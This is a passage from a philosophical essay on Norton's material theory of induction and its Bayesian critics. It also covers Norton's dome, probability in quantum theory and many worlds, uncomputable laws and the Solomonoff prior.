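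Norton accepts that all the local facts, joined into one enormous fact, would justify every induction. But to use that fact for an induction about bismuth, a person would have to find the part about bismuth and ignore the rest. Hospitality is not a universal principle either. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, a set of replies to reviewers of his book of the same name, Norton (2025) insists that a world is hospitable only to particular inferences. Ours is hospitable to the inference about bismuth but not to the one about noon in Pittsburgh.

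The premise that every induction fails in some world is secure, and Belot's theorems prove a precise version of it for methods that predict sequences. Meta-induction can also fail, because its regret bound only limits how much worse it does than its rivals. The premise that no universal fact justifies induction is less secure, because Norton supports it mainly with the failure of past attempts to find such a fact, which is itself inductive evidence.

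### A local fact at work

Norton's most detailed example is Galileo's law of fall. Galileo found that the distances a body falls in successive equal intervals of time are in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, but 11 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes.

Galileo also believed that the ratios are the same for any unit of time. Doubling the unit adds the distances together in pairs. For the odd numbers, 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11 make 4, 12 and 20, which are still in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5. For the primes, 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 11 + 13 make 4, 12 and 24, or 1 to 3 to 6, so the ratios change.

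Norton has proved that the ratios of the distances fallen in successive intervals are independent of the unit of time only if the total distance fallen in time t is proportional to t^p, for some p greater than 0. The distance fallen during interval number t is then proportional to t^p − (t − 1)^p, which is 1 for the first interval and 2^p − 1 for the second. One measured ratio therefore determines p, and therefore the whole law. If the second distance is three times the first, then 2^p = 4, so p = 2 and the later distances follow the odd numbers.

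The same reasoning would work in many worlds with different laws. If the second distance were seven times the first, p would be 3, and the distances would run 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on. The reasoning would fail where falling has its own time scale. In a very thick atmosphere, for example, a falling body soon reaches a steady speed, and changing the unit of time would change the ratios. It would also fail if the law of fall were due to change at noon tomorrow.

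Norton sees a practical benefit in treating inductions this way, because it moves the risk from a rule to a fact that people can test. Nobody knows how to measure the reliability of "generalise from what you have seen", but people can investigate whether the ratios depend on the unit of time. However, no test before noon tomorrow could rule out a change at noon.

### Whether the argument reaches the probability axioms

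Norton counts calculations with probabilities as deductive, so Bayes' theorem holds in every world. *What Powers Inductive Inference?* places the inductive risk in representing support by probabilities, in choosing particular probabilities, and in accepting a proposition as true once its probability is high. A Bayesian can avoid the last risk by stopping at a credence of 0.99 instead of accepting the proposition. The risk in choosing a prior is unavoidable, and Norton's argument plainly applies to it.

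The view applies to the probability axioms only if the facts of some world make probabilities the wrong way to represent support. Norton thinks some do. One of his examples is the dome, whose physics gives no chances for when the ball will roll. Another comes from the abandoned steady-state theory of cosmology, in which hydrogen atoms appear randomly and uniformly throughout infinite space. Suppose we divide that space into equal cubes and ask which one a certain atom will appear in. Giving every cube the same positive credence makes the total exceed 1, while giving every cube zero makes the total zero if credences are countably additive. But a reasoner can drop countable additivity and remain coherent.

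A fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, poses a further problem for the ordinary addition rule. Norton argues that in a fair lottery, the chance of an outcome can depend only on how many tickets would produce it and how many would not. Even numbers, odd numbers, multiples of four and even numbers that are not multiples of four should then all have the same chance, because each set contains infinitely many tickets and leaves out infinitely many. But the even numbers are made up of the multiples of four and the remaining even numbers, so the addition rule requires that chance to equal twice itself. It must therefore be zero, which contradicts the requirement that the chances of even and odd should add up to 1.

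The conclusion depends on Norton's account of fairness. The philosopher Matthew Parker has proposed a different comparison, which makes a multiple of four less likely than an even number because whenever a multiple of four wins, an even number wins too. But "even" and "odd" are then no longer comparable. A third option is to give each ticket a credence of zero and "even" a credence of 1/2. This satisfies all three axioms but makes the numbers on the tickets matter in a way that Norton thinks is unfair. The existence of inhospitable worlds counts against priors but does not decide between these options. To count against the axioms, Norton needs a separate argument about each strange system.

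### Putting the facts into the prior

A Bayesian can also try to account for Norton's examples by treating facts about elements and weather as part of the prior, while using the same updating rule everywhere. Suppose a metal's melting point could be any of 1,000 temperatures, all equally likely. A reasoner has a credence of 0.99 that all samples of a metal share one melting point, and 0.01 that each sample has an independent one. After one sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, the reasoner's credence that the next will do the same is about 0.99. If the same person thinks that noon temperatures in Pittsburgh vary independently over 20 equally likely values, then after one reading of 8°C their credence that the next will be the same is only 0.05. Conditionalisation therefore agrees with Norton that the induction about bismuth is strong and the one about Pittsburgh is weak.

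It also lets the reasoner find out that a world is inhospitable. If the second sample melts at 612°C, the credence in a shared melting point drops to zero, and the credence that a third sample will melt at 271°C falls to 0.001. If the second sample also melts at 271°C, the credence in a shared melting point rises to 0.99999. In Norton's theory, whether the inference is justified depends on whether a fact is true, so the theory has no comparable way to express being 99% sure of that fact.

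Norton would answer that the 0.99 came from chemistry. He calls Bayesianism "a rather weak system" that produces little until someone supplies the probabilities, and then it becomes a small inductive logic for one subject. Many Bayesians agree. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, notes that they readily admit that their priors assume a world friendly to induction, and that they have no answer for someone who starts with a different prior.

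So the Bayesian can keep a universal rule, but only a rule of consistency. Norton objects to treating it as more than that. In 2020, when the philosopher John Earman accused him of undervaluing the Bayesian account, Norton called this "a fair rebuke" and said that his target was only the claim that probabilities fit every case. He wants anyone who uses probabilities to show what facts make them suitable. This is good advice for a person measuring melting points, and following it doesn't require changing the rule.

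### How induction could have started

Kelly accepts that most scientific inductions rely on local facts, but doubts that all of them could. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike, and on Norton's theory they must already have known some other fact to do so. Before anyone had any inductive knowledge, people knew only what they had observed and what followed from it deductively. Norton's examples of justifying facts all go beyond this, so it is hard to see how anyone could have made a first induction.

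Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, similarly objects that local inductions involve general principles that themselves need support, which brings back the old problem of induction. Worrall proposes replacing induction with a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction, the method of testing hypotheses by their consequences.

Norton could reply that a fact need only be true to justify an inference, and in 2020 he said that it can do so even if the person making the inference has never heard of it. Kelly had already explained why this gives Norton no advantage. If truth were enough, a defender of a universal rule could say that the rule is justified because it happens to work in our world, and Hume's problem would not be a problem for anyone. Norton answers that he is describing how propositions support one another and leaves the justification of beliefs to others.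 But a person in an unfamiliar world needs to know what to believe. Two people could have identical memories of snowy winters, one in a stable climate and the other in a climate that had just begun to warm, and neither could tell which of them was justified.

In *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, Norton (2009) denies that there was ever a moment like the one Kelly describes. He says early humans would not have separated inferences from hunches and hearsay. He also argues that even observing that a ball is red requires general knowledge about balls and colours. Kelly answered an earlier version of this point by saying that being able to sort red things from others is a skill, which is different from knowing that some generalisation is true.

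### The arch and its scaffolding

Norton's better reply is that scientific claims can support each other, like the two sides of an arch. Kelly's question assumes that science is like a tower, in which each layer rests only on those below it. Astronomers fit ellipses to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity predicts elliptical orbits, and the elliptical orbits are in turn evidence for Newton's law. Archaeologists use historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and use radiocarbon dating to check historical dates.

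According to Norton's 2025 summary of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, a scientist may use an unsupported hypothesis to justify an induction but must later find independent evidence for it. Ptolemy's followers worked out the distances of the planets by supposing that they moved on tightly packed spheres. No independent evidence for the spheres was ever found, so the inferred distances lost their justification. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets circle the Sun also gave distances, and it later gained support from Newton's mechanics.

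Julien Tricard, one of the reviewers in 2025, objected that a proposition can lend support only if it already has some, which a circle of propositions does not provide. Norton replied that circles are common in science and do no harm unless they lead to contradictions or leave something undetermined, and that scientists routinely correct both faults. Raphael Scholl asked for more assurance that the circles are harmless. In another set of replies, accepted in August 2026, Norton wrote that no short proof is possible and that the only way to check is to go through a science part by part. He added that any scientist who found an unsupported part could become famous by overturning it, and that mature sciences have survived such attempts for a long time.

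The arch describes well how established sciences hold together, but Chen's changing law exposes a gap in it as an answer to Hume. A rival science could have the same laws as ours until noon tomorrow and different ones afterwards. Its parts would support one another just as ours do, and it would fit every observation so far. Norton argues that competition between two such systems can't last, because new evidence will favour one, which will then gain more facts to infer with while the other loses them. But none of that evidence can arrive before noon. The long survival of mature sciences can't decide between the two systems either, since both predict it.

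Norton also says that Hume's problem cannot be stated without universal rules. That may be true if the problem is how to justify a rule, but someone can ask why stones should fall tomorrow without mentioning any rule. Norton says science begins when people adopt a hypothesis before they have evidence for it and then test it. A Bayesian prior plays much the same role, and it also leaves open which hypotheses to try first.

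### Disagreements that facts do not settle

Daniel Steel's *The Facts of the Matter*, an early response to the material theory, raised the different objection that material facts do not settle the main disputes between theories of induction, which are about induction's proper aims and standards. Steel was nonetheless sympathetic to the idea that different subjects need different methods.

A well-known puzzle in statistics illustrates Steel's point. Someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. They may have planned to toss it exactly 12 times, or to stop at the third tail. If the coin is fair, the probability of getting at least 9 heads is 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second. Statisticians who judge a procedure by how often it would mislead them in repeated use, and who treat probabilities below 0.05 as significant, will draw different conclusions in the two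 cases. A Bayesian will draw the same conclusion in both, because the plan does not affect the relative likelihoods of different biases in the coin. The two sides can therefore agree about every fact, including the plan, and still disagree about what the tosses show.

In 2020 another critic, Benjamin Genta, objected that the theory gives no way to tell good justifying facts from bad ones in arguments by analogy. Norton replied that the good ones are true and the bad ones are false. That answer doesn't help with the coin, since both sides already have the true facts. An account of induction needs some view about what induction is for, and people in any world could disagree about that.

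### Expecting simple laws

Chen replaces Norton's many local facts with a single expectation, applied everywhere, that a simpler proposition is more likely to be a law, other things being equal. The principle is about which propositions are laws, not just which are true, because a version about truth would conflict with the probability axioms. Newton's law entails the more complicated claim "either Newton's law or the law that changes at time t holds", so that claim must be at least as probable as Newton's law. But a reasoner can still think that Newton's law is more likely than that claim to be the actual law.

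This expectation fits both of Norton's inferences without requiring nature to be uniform. Simple laws governing atoms can explain why every sample of bismuth melts at the same temperature, while equally simple laws governing air and sunlight produce different weather on different days.

The principle also supplies the credences with which an inquiry starts. In the example of the stones, equal priors left the credence in a fourth fall at only 1/2. If constant falling instead starts with a credence of 0.5, falling by chance with 0.49, and the law that stones rise after three falls with 0.01 because of its complexity, the credence in a fourth fall becomes 0.93. Setting the credences this way requires no earlier induction, so Kelly's objection does not arise.

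Norton is deeply sceptical about simplicity as a general guide. He notes that scientists who study growth prefer exponential curves to polynomials, although an exponential written as a polynomial has infinitely many terms. They count a curve as simple when it suits what they already know about the subject. Einstein spent his later years looking for laws that were simple in the mathematics of four-dimensional spacetime, but most later theories of quantum gravity do not start from such a spacetime. These examples show that judging simplicity well requires some local knowledge. They do less to discredit a mild preference for laws without an arbitrary date in them, which is all that the example of the stones requires.

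Norton's argument about inhospitable worlds still applies to Chen's principle, because some possible worlds have complicated laws. Suppose that in one of them stones will start rising at noon tomorrow, and someone who has only ever seen them fall expects them to keep falling. Chen would call this person reasonable but mistaken, whereas Norton would call the inference unjustified, although the person had no way to discover this.

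## Laws without chances, and quantum events

Norton's main example against the use of probabilities is the dome, where Newton's laws allow more than one future but assign no chances to them. Quantum physics raises a different difficulty in our own world.

### A ball that may move at any time

A ball, small enough to count as a point, rests on top of a frictionless dome. Let r be its distance from the top, measured along the surface. Norton (2007), in *Induction without Probabilities*, chooses a shape on which the outward force is √r in suitable units. For a ball of mass 1, Newton's second law then reads

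d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is that r stays at 0 forever. But for every time T there is another solution, in which the ball rests until T and then moves according to

r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

Differentiating this twice gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so the ball obeys Newton's law throughout. At time T, its distance, speed and acceleration are all zero. T is therefore the last moment of rest, and the motion has no first moment at which one could look for a cause.

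The reversed motion is easier to picture. A ball pushed up the dome at exactly the right speed reaches the top in a finite time and stops. On a round dome, a ball with just enough speed to reach the top would take forever to get there. Norton's dome is different because the downhill force on the ball stays comparatively strong near the top.

Norton's other examples include an endless row of dominoes that stand closer and closer together. The domino at the near end takes half a second to fall once struck, the next a quarter, the one after that an eighth, and so on. The whole row can fall within a second, with each domino struck by the one behind it and none falling first. Newtonian systems with infinitely many parts generally allow such behavior. Norton finds a similar gap in general relativity, which allows many different universes to emerge from an initial singularity but gives no probabilities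 for them.

### Why a time constant adds physics

Radioactive atoms also change without a trigger, but physicists have a law of chances for them. The chance that an atom decays within time t is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, is the half-life divided by 0.693. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,730 years, so τ is about 8,270 years and the chance of decay within 20 years is 0.0024. Someone who knows this chance should have the same credence, a rule that David Lewis named the principal principle.

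If any law of chances fits the dome, it is the decay law. A ball that has rested for an hour is in the same state as one that has rested for a second, so its chance of moving cannot depend on how long it has rested. If Q(t) is the probability that the ball is still at rest after time t, then Q(t + u) must equal Q(t) × Q(u). Only the decay law satisfies this equation, apart from the cases where the ball is certain to move at once or never to move.

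The difficulty is choosing τ. Norton calculates that if τ is a millisecond, the ball has a 0.999 probability of moving within 7 milliseconds. If τ is a thousand years, the probability that it moves within a year is only 0.001. Newton's laws give no reason to prefer either value. One could calculate a time from the dome's size and the strength of gravity, but nothing connects that time to when the ball moves. Norton concludes that picking any τ means adding to the dome's physics, not just reasoning about it.

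Other distributions have the same problem. Giving equal probability to every second makes the total infinite and implies that the ball is twice as likely to move between 2 and 4 seconds as between 1 and 2. Without countable additivity, every finite interval can have a probability of zero while the total is still 1. The ball is then certain to wait longer than one second. But 1/T describes the departure time equally well, and treating it the same way makes it certain that 1/T is greater than 1, so that the ball moves within one second.

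Vanpoucke and Wenmackers (2020), in *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems*, divide time into infinitely small steps, so that each state fixes the next, and let the ball's starting position and speed differ from zero by infinitely small amounts. Treating these differences as equally likely, they find that a single solution has probability 1. They describe the differences as hidden variables that turn an indeterministic theory into a deterministic one. This does not answer Norton, who stipulates that the ball starts exactly at rest and exactly at the top, with no hidden variables.

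### Three values instead of numbers

Norton replaces probabilities with a logic that uses only what Newton's laws allow. The support that B gives to A is "necessary" if B entails A, "impossible" if B entails that A is false, and "possible" otherwise.

| Evidence | Hypothesis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The ball moves between 10 and 20 seconds | It moves in the first 100 seconds | Necessary |
| The ball is at rest at the start | It moves in the first 10 seconds | Possible |
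| The ball is at rest at the start | It moves between 10 and 20 seconds | Possible |
| The ball is at rest at the start | It moves in the first 20 seconds | Possible |
| The ball moves in the first 10 seconds | It moves between 20 and 30 seconds | Impossible |

This logic is not additive. The ball can start moving in the first 10 seconds or in the next 10, but not both, and either way it starts moving in the first 20. All three events are merely "possible", so if "possible" were a number x, the addition rule would require x + x = x, and x would be zero. But "the ball moves at some time" and "the ball never moves" are also merely possible, so both would have the value zero, even though their values must add up to 1 because one of them must be true.

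Norton sees this as the right way to represent complete ignorance. Suppose two balls may each be red or black, and someone knows nothing else about them. They have no reason to prefer any of "two red", "one red" and "none red", or any of the four results that specify the colour of each ball in order. If equal support means equal probability, these two judgements conflict, because "one red" has probability 1/3 on the first and 1/2 on the second. In the three-valued logic they are compatible, because a result can have the same support as each of the ways it could come about.

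The drawback is that the logic leaves out comparisons we can make by deduction. A ball that moves in the first 10 seconds also moves in the first 20, but one that moves in the first 20 may not move in the first 10, so a bet on 20 seconds is at least as good as a bet on 10 at the same price. Norton could correctly reply that the bettor needs only deduction to choose between these bets, but deduction doesn't help the bettor choose between the first 10 seconds and the hour after them.

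### Credences that are not chances

A subjective Bayesian can agree with Norton about the physics and still have a credence about when the ball will move. Appleby argues in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* that probabilities describe what people can reasonably expect, not what is physically the case. Suppose Alice buys one of a million lottery tickets and wins. She could not reasonably have expected to win, and because this is a claim about her expectations, it would be true even if the draw were fully determined in advance. Laplace used probabilities constantly, although he believed that everything was determined. On this view, someone whose credences follow the decay law with a τ of one minute is not claiming that the dome has a time constant.

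Norton answers that this changes the question from what the evidence supports to how someone should express an opinion. He also notes that subjective Bayesians usually excuse an arbitrary prior by promising that evidence will eventually outweigh it. But watching the ball only rules out departure times that have already passed and provides no evidence about later ones. The choice of τ therefore remains mere opinion for as long as the ball rests.

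These answers count against the idea that evidence always singles out one credence, but not against coherence, because the Dutch book argument applies to bets about the ball as it does to other bets. The dome provides no reason to have one set of coherent credences instead of another.

A Bayesian who finds every value of τ arbitrary might spread credence over all of them. If the prior density for the rate 1/τ falls off exponentially, for example, the credence that the ball will have moved by time t is t/(t + s), where s is a constant that the reasoner must choose. This credence is 1/2 at time s, so the prior also contains an arbitrary time scale.

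To avoid choosing a scale for τ, the reasoner could give equal weight to every tenfold range: 1 to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, and so on without end in both directions. Because there are infinitely many ranges, equal weights cannot add up to 1. Yet they yield ordinary credences once the reasoner has seen one ball move. If that ball moved at time t₁, the credence that a second ball will move by time t is t/(t + t₁). The reasoner is then 50% confident that the second ball will move sooner than the first did, which seems sensible.

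Norton rejects this kind of learning because it assumes that the domes share some tendency. He argues that if Newton's laws are the whole truth about the domes, records of other domes are as useless as a gambler's records of a well-made roulette wheel. His argument is sound for someone certain that they are, but anyone less certain can reasonably use a prior over τ to find out.

### Sets of probabilities

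Imprecise probability, another Bayesian reply, represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. The person updates each function by conditionalisation, and the range of values across the set shows how unsure they are. For Walley's cautious bettors, the buying price is the lowest probability in the set and the selling price is the highest.

For the dome, the set might contain the decay law with every possible value of τ. The probability that the ball moves in the first 10 seconds then ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. But the probability that it first moves between 10 and 20 seconds is x − x², where x = exp(−10/τ), and this is never more than 1/4. To remove that limit, the person must add every other distribution over departure times to the set. They are then left with Norton's three verdicts: certainly true, certainly false, and anything in between.

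Norton objects that such a set only simulates a logic that isn't probabilistic. He compares it to a curved surface whose geometry is non-Euclidean even though the space around it is Euclidean. He makes the same objection using invented measures that multiply where probabilities add. Taking logarithms turns these measures back into probabilities, so they can reproduce every Bayesian result, but nobody would call them the universal logic of induction.

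Norton is right that the ranges do not add up as probabilities do. Still, the probability functions do more than help with calculation here, because they also give betting prices that no bookmaker can exploit. A more serious drawback is that the person may never learn. If the set contains, for each τ, a function that gives it probability 1, then the full range remains however many domes the person watches, because conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1 in a τ that the evidence allows.

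### A hundred domes that agree

The philosopher Richard Dawid used the dome to argue against Norton's own theory. Suppose that someone sets up 100 domes and every ball moves after exactly 16.8 seconds. In 2018, Dawid and Norton disagreed about whether this supports a rule that balls move after 16.8 seconds. Dawid agreed that the results do not contradict the dome's physics, since it makes no probabilistic predictions, but he argued that "raw enumerative induction" in such a strong case forces us to accept the rule. Norton argued that the results do not support the rule if the physics is complete, because all times are equally possible. On his view, expecting another 16.8 seconds would be like expecting red at roulette because the last 20 spins were red.

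Norton allows one exception. A gambler who sees 20 blacks in a row, a run with a probability of about one in a million on a fair wheel, may reasonably suspect a cheating device. Similarly, someone watching the domes may begin to suspect unknown physics, and that suspicion would justify a prediction.

Bayesian arithmetic can express this suspicion. Suppose a reasoner gives odds of a million to one against a hidden mechanism that makes all the balls wait equally long, with the decay law for some unknown τ as the alternative. The first ball moves at 16.8 seconds, which we can assume for simplicity favours neither hypothesis. Under the decay law, each later ball has a probability of at most 0.0022 of matching that time to the nearest tenth of a second, whatever the value of τ. Under the hidden mechanism, a match is certain. Three matches therefore multiply the odds in favour of the hidden mechanism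 by at least 95 million, bringing them to at least 95 to 1. But the reasoner needed the decay law for this result, because the dome's physics gives no likelihood for the matches.

For the same reason, Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, rejects the comparison with roulette. A gambler at a fair wheel knows that the spins are independent and that each has a particular chance of landing on black, but an observer of the dome knows neither of these things. Peden agrees with Dawid that the prediction of 16.8 seconds is reasonable, but argues that Norton's theory can justify it without any new physics.

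Peden imagines 20,000 trials instead of 100 and finds a suitable local fact in the arithmetic of large groups. In any finite population of trials, over 99% of the subsets of 20,000 have a share of balls moving at 16.8 seconds that is within one percentage point of the share in the whole population. The observed trials are one subset of this size, so they are probably typical, in an everyday sense of "probably". Since all the observed balls moved at 16.8 seconds, nearly all the rest should too. Peden accepts that evidence of biased sampling would undermine the inference, but nothing in Dawid's story suggests any bias.

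The counting is correct, but it shows what the subsets of a known population are like, and the observer needs to infer an unknown population from one subset. If every sequence of results counts equally, most populations that contain those 20,000 trials do not resemble them, so an observer with the equal-sequences prior never learns from the trials. Peden's fact about subsets holds in every world, including one where balls stop moving at 16.8 seconds after the 20,000th trial, so it cannot by itself explain why our world, or the world of the dome, is favorable to the prediction.

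### Quantum measurements without a joint distribution

Quantum theory does supply chances, but no single distribution covers all events at once. Norton contrasts this with genetics. If one of two siblings carries a rare mutation, the probability that the other carries it is about 1/2. A single distribution covers both children, because each either has the mutation or does not, whether or not anyone tests them.

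A measurement of an electron's spin along any direction has two possible results, up and down. Physicists can prepare two electrons in a "singlet state", in which measurements along the same direction always give opposite results, however far apart the electrons are. A test that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969, called the CHSH inequality after their initials, shows that the results can't be explained just by each electron carrying a definite answer for every direction, as each sibling carries a definite gene.

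Two experimenters each receive one electron from such a pair. The first measures spin along direction A or A′, and the second along B or B′. They record up as +1 and down as −1, and multiply their two results. After many pairs, they have an average product for each of the four combinations of directions, which they combine as follows:

S = average(AB) + average(AB′) + average(A′B) − average(A′B′)

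Suppose every pair had definite results for all four directions. The sum for a single pair would be A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′). B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore 2 or −2, and S must lie between −2 and 2 for every probability distribution over the 16 possible combinations of results.

In quantum theory, the average product for two directions at an angle θ is −cos θ. Let A and A′ be at 0° and 90°, and B and B′ at 45° and −45°. The first three averages are then −0.71 and the fourth is +0.71, so S is −2√2, or about −2.83. Experiments have repeatedly found values beyond the limit of 2. No single distribution over the results for A, A′, B and B′ can match all four experiments.

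Within each experiment, the ordinary axioms of probability hold. With A and B, for example, the two results agree on up with probability 0.07 and on down with probability 0.07, and each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.43, for a total of 1. A reasoner can also put all four experiments into one hypothesis space by including the choice of directions. This gives 16 possibilities, and if each choice has a credence of 1/4, the credences in the 16 possibilities are coherent.

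A single probability distribution fails to cover the results only when the reasoner includes measurements that nobody makes and assumes that the result for A would be the same whichever direction the other experimenter chose. In some interpretations of quantum theory, that assumption is false, so there are more than four quantities and a single distribution can cover them. In others, unperformed measurements have no results. A bet on the result of an unperformed measurement could never pay out, so the usual arguments for coherence do not require a credence in it.

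### New logic or an extra rule

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1960s that quantum physics gives us reason to revise logic. Suppose measuring an electron's spin along the x direction is certain to give "up". In quantum logic, "up along x, and either up or down along z" is true. But no quantum state gives definite results along both x and z, so "up along x and up along z" and "up along x and down along z" are both false. This violates the classical distributive law, by which "A, and either B or C" is equivalent to "A and B, or A and C".

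Quantum logic also changes the arithmetic of probability. In classical logic, the probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" have the same sum as the probabilities of A and B. For this electron, up along x has probability 1 and up along z has probability 1/2, for a sum of 1.5. But in quantum logic, "up along x or up along z" has probability 1 and "up along x and up along z" has probability 0, for a sum of 1. Putnam later gave up the proposal. One reason to doubt it is that the recorded results of the experiments obey classical logic, like any other marks on paper.

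A second approach leaves the choice of logic open and derives the probability axioms from it. In 2001 Jeff Paris extended the Dutch book argument to several non-classical logics, and the philosopher Robert Williams later did the same for the accuracy argument. Roughly, coherent credences are weighted averages of the truth values that propositions could have. If there is a third possible case, in which neither A nor not-A is true, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three cases give credences of 0.4 in A and 0.4 in not-A. In classical logic, the same averaging gives the usual axioms.

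This approach shows that probability does not depend on one particular logic, but it doesn't give the credences physicists need for electrons. If "up along z" counts as true only when it is certain, then "up along z" and "down along z" are both false for the electron above, and "up or down" is true. The recipe would give these statements credences of 0, 0 and 1. Physicists who measure the electron find each result half the time, so they need a credence of 1/2 in each. These credences are about the measurement's results, to which classical logic and the ordinary addition rule apply.

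Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that keeps both classical logic and the probability axioms. Its defenders regard quantum states as an agent's credences about measurement results. They treat the Born rule, which gives the probabilities in quantum theory, as an extra requirement on how credences about different experiments should fit together.

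The requirement can be stated for a single spin. There is a reference measurement with four possible results, H₁ to H₄, which correspond to the corners of a tetrahedron. Suppose an agent plans to make this measurement and then measure spin along z. The ordinary rules of probability give

P(up) = sum of P(Hᵢ) × P(up | Hᵢ)

If the agent skips the reference measurement, the Born rule gives instead

P(up) = sum of [3P(Hᵢ) − 1/2] × P(up | Hᵢ)

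Suppose the electron is certain to be up along z if left alone, and one corner of the tetrahedron points that way. The four reference results then have probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the probabilities of "up" after each are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The first formula gives 2/3 and the second gives 1. Both are right, because the first applies when the reference measurement is made and the second when it is not, and making that measurement disturbs the electron. The axioms alone do not relate credences about one experiment to credences about another.

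Norton draws a more radical conclusion from similar mathematics. He proposes that the basic measure of support for quantum systems is a density operator, the object from which physicists calculate the probabilities for every measurement, rather than a probability. For a single spin, it amounts to three numbers, the average results of measurements along three perpendicular directions. A density operator still gives ordinary probabilities for each experiment someone might perform, so Norton and the QBists would expect the same results. QBism requires the smaller change to Bayesian reasoning. It also separates what depends on physics from what does not, since in a world without quantum effects the extra rule would be wrong but the axioms would stay the same.

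### Credence when every outcome occurs

All these responses assume that a measurement has one result. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, every possible result occurs. The quantum state of the universe evolves deterministically and divides into branches, each containing a version of the experimenter who sees one result. Before a measurement whose possible results are "up" and "down", someone who accepts this theory is certain that both will occur, so it is unclear what a credence of 0.9 in "up" could be about.

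Defenders of many worlds have tried to derive the Born rule from symmetries, from principles of rational decision, or from an observer's uncertainty about which branch they are on. Counting branches does not yield the rule. If the rule gives 0.9 for one result and 0.1 for the other, there may still be one branch for each, which would suggest a probability of 1/2. Defenders also agree that the number of branches is not well defined.

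In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no derivation of the Born rule can work. They say that a theory can acquire such a rule in three ways: as a basic law, by deduction from other principles, or by induction from past results. The Born rule can't be a basic law of many worlds, because it concerns branches, which are not among the theory's basic ingredients. The theory has to derive branches, so it can't also stipulate their properties, just as one could not derive chairs from chemistry and then decree that they are all yellow.

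Deduction fails, in their view, because probabilities need a process that selects an outcome. A jar may hold 43 red marbles out of 100, but there is no 43% probability of red until someone draws a marble. Likewise, a dartboard's symmetry gives no probabilities for where a dart will land unless someone throws one. In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing selects a branch. An objection to using principles of rational choice is that people on some branches violate them and prosper, and one cannot dismiss those branches as improbable without assuming the rule in question. A Dutch book doesn't guarantee a loss either, since on some branches the bookmaker fails to go through with the bets.

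In the many-worlds theory, induction fails because every possible future follows every possible past. An observer who has seen the Born rule confirmed a thousand times has some successors who will see it confirmed again and others who will see it fail. In a single world, the future may resemble the past, though nobody can prove that it will. Adlam and Barandes argue that many worlds rules out this possibility for observers in general. The theory would then undermine its own evidence, because physicists accept quantum theory largely on the basis of observed frequencies.

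The last point is the most damaging, but it may also apply to a single world with real chances. Misleading runs of results are possible there too, and some people who ignore the chances will prosper. The usual reason given for matching credences to chances is that doing so will probably lead to success, which also assumes what it is supposed to justify. Defenders of many worlds, such as the philosopher David Papineau, have argued that their view is therefore no worse off than its rivals. Adlam and Barandes would answer that a single world at least contains one actual sequence of results, which a prediction can get right or wrong.

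Having a credence also doesn't require a selection process. Suppose an experimenter's assistant writes down the result and seals it in an envelope. Each version of the experimenter then has an envelope containing one result, but doesn't know which. Each version can sensibly have a credence about what is inside, even though nothing selected that version from the others. Exactly one answer is correct on each branch, so the accuracy argument for coherence still applies. But credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are as coherent as credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so choosing between them requires the Born rule.

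## Laws that no computer could simulate

A computer can calculate the Born rule's probabilities as precisely as anyone wants, but other possible laws do not allow this. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, now called a Turing machine, and proved that there are well-defined problems it cannot solve. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's output, running forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

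Suppose that in some world, stone number n falls if program number n eventually stops, and rises if it doesn't. This law can be stated in one sentence and has no exceptions, but no program can predict what every stone will do. A Bayesian in that world can still have a credence about each stone. However, if their hypothesis space contains only laws that a computer could run, it omits the true law, and conditionalisation cannot add it.

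### A prior over every program

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers all computable laws at once. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

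M(x) is a sum over the programs whose output begins with the bit string x, leaving out any program that only adds further bits to one already counted. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum, and a 20-bit program contributes about a millionth. After observing x, the credence that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Suppose 1,000 zeros have appeared and only two programs fit them, a 20-bit program that prints zeros forever and a 35-bit program that prints 1,000 zeros and then ones. The shorter program has 2¹⁵ times the weight of the longer one, so the credence in another zero is 0.99997.

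Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more. These programs can make the credence that the next bit is 0 and the credence that it is 1 add up to less than 1. A defender of the prior can treat the shortfall as credence that the sequence ends, or rescale the credences to make them coherent.

The prior is attractive mainly because its errors are bounded. Suppose a 500-bit program prints the whole history of a world. That program always fits the evidence, so M never falls below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ on the true sequence. M at least halves each time the prior assigns a credence of 1/2 or less to the bit that actually comes next, so this can happen at most 500 times, however long the world lasts. If the laws are probabilistic and a program can calculate the chances, the prior's credences are almost certain to approach them.

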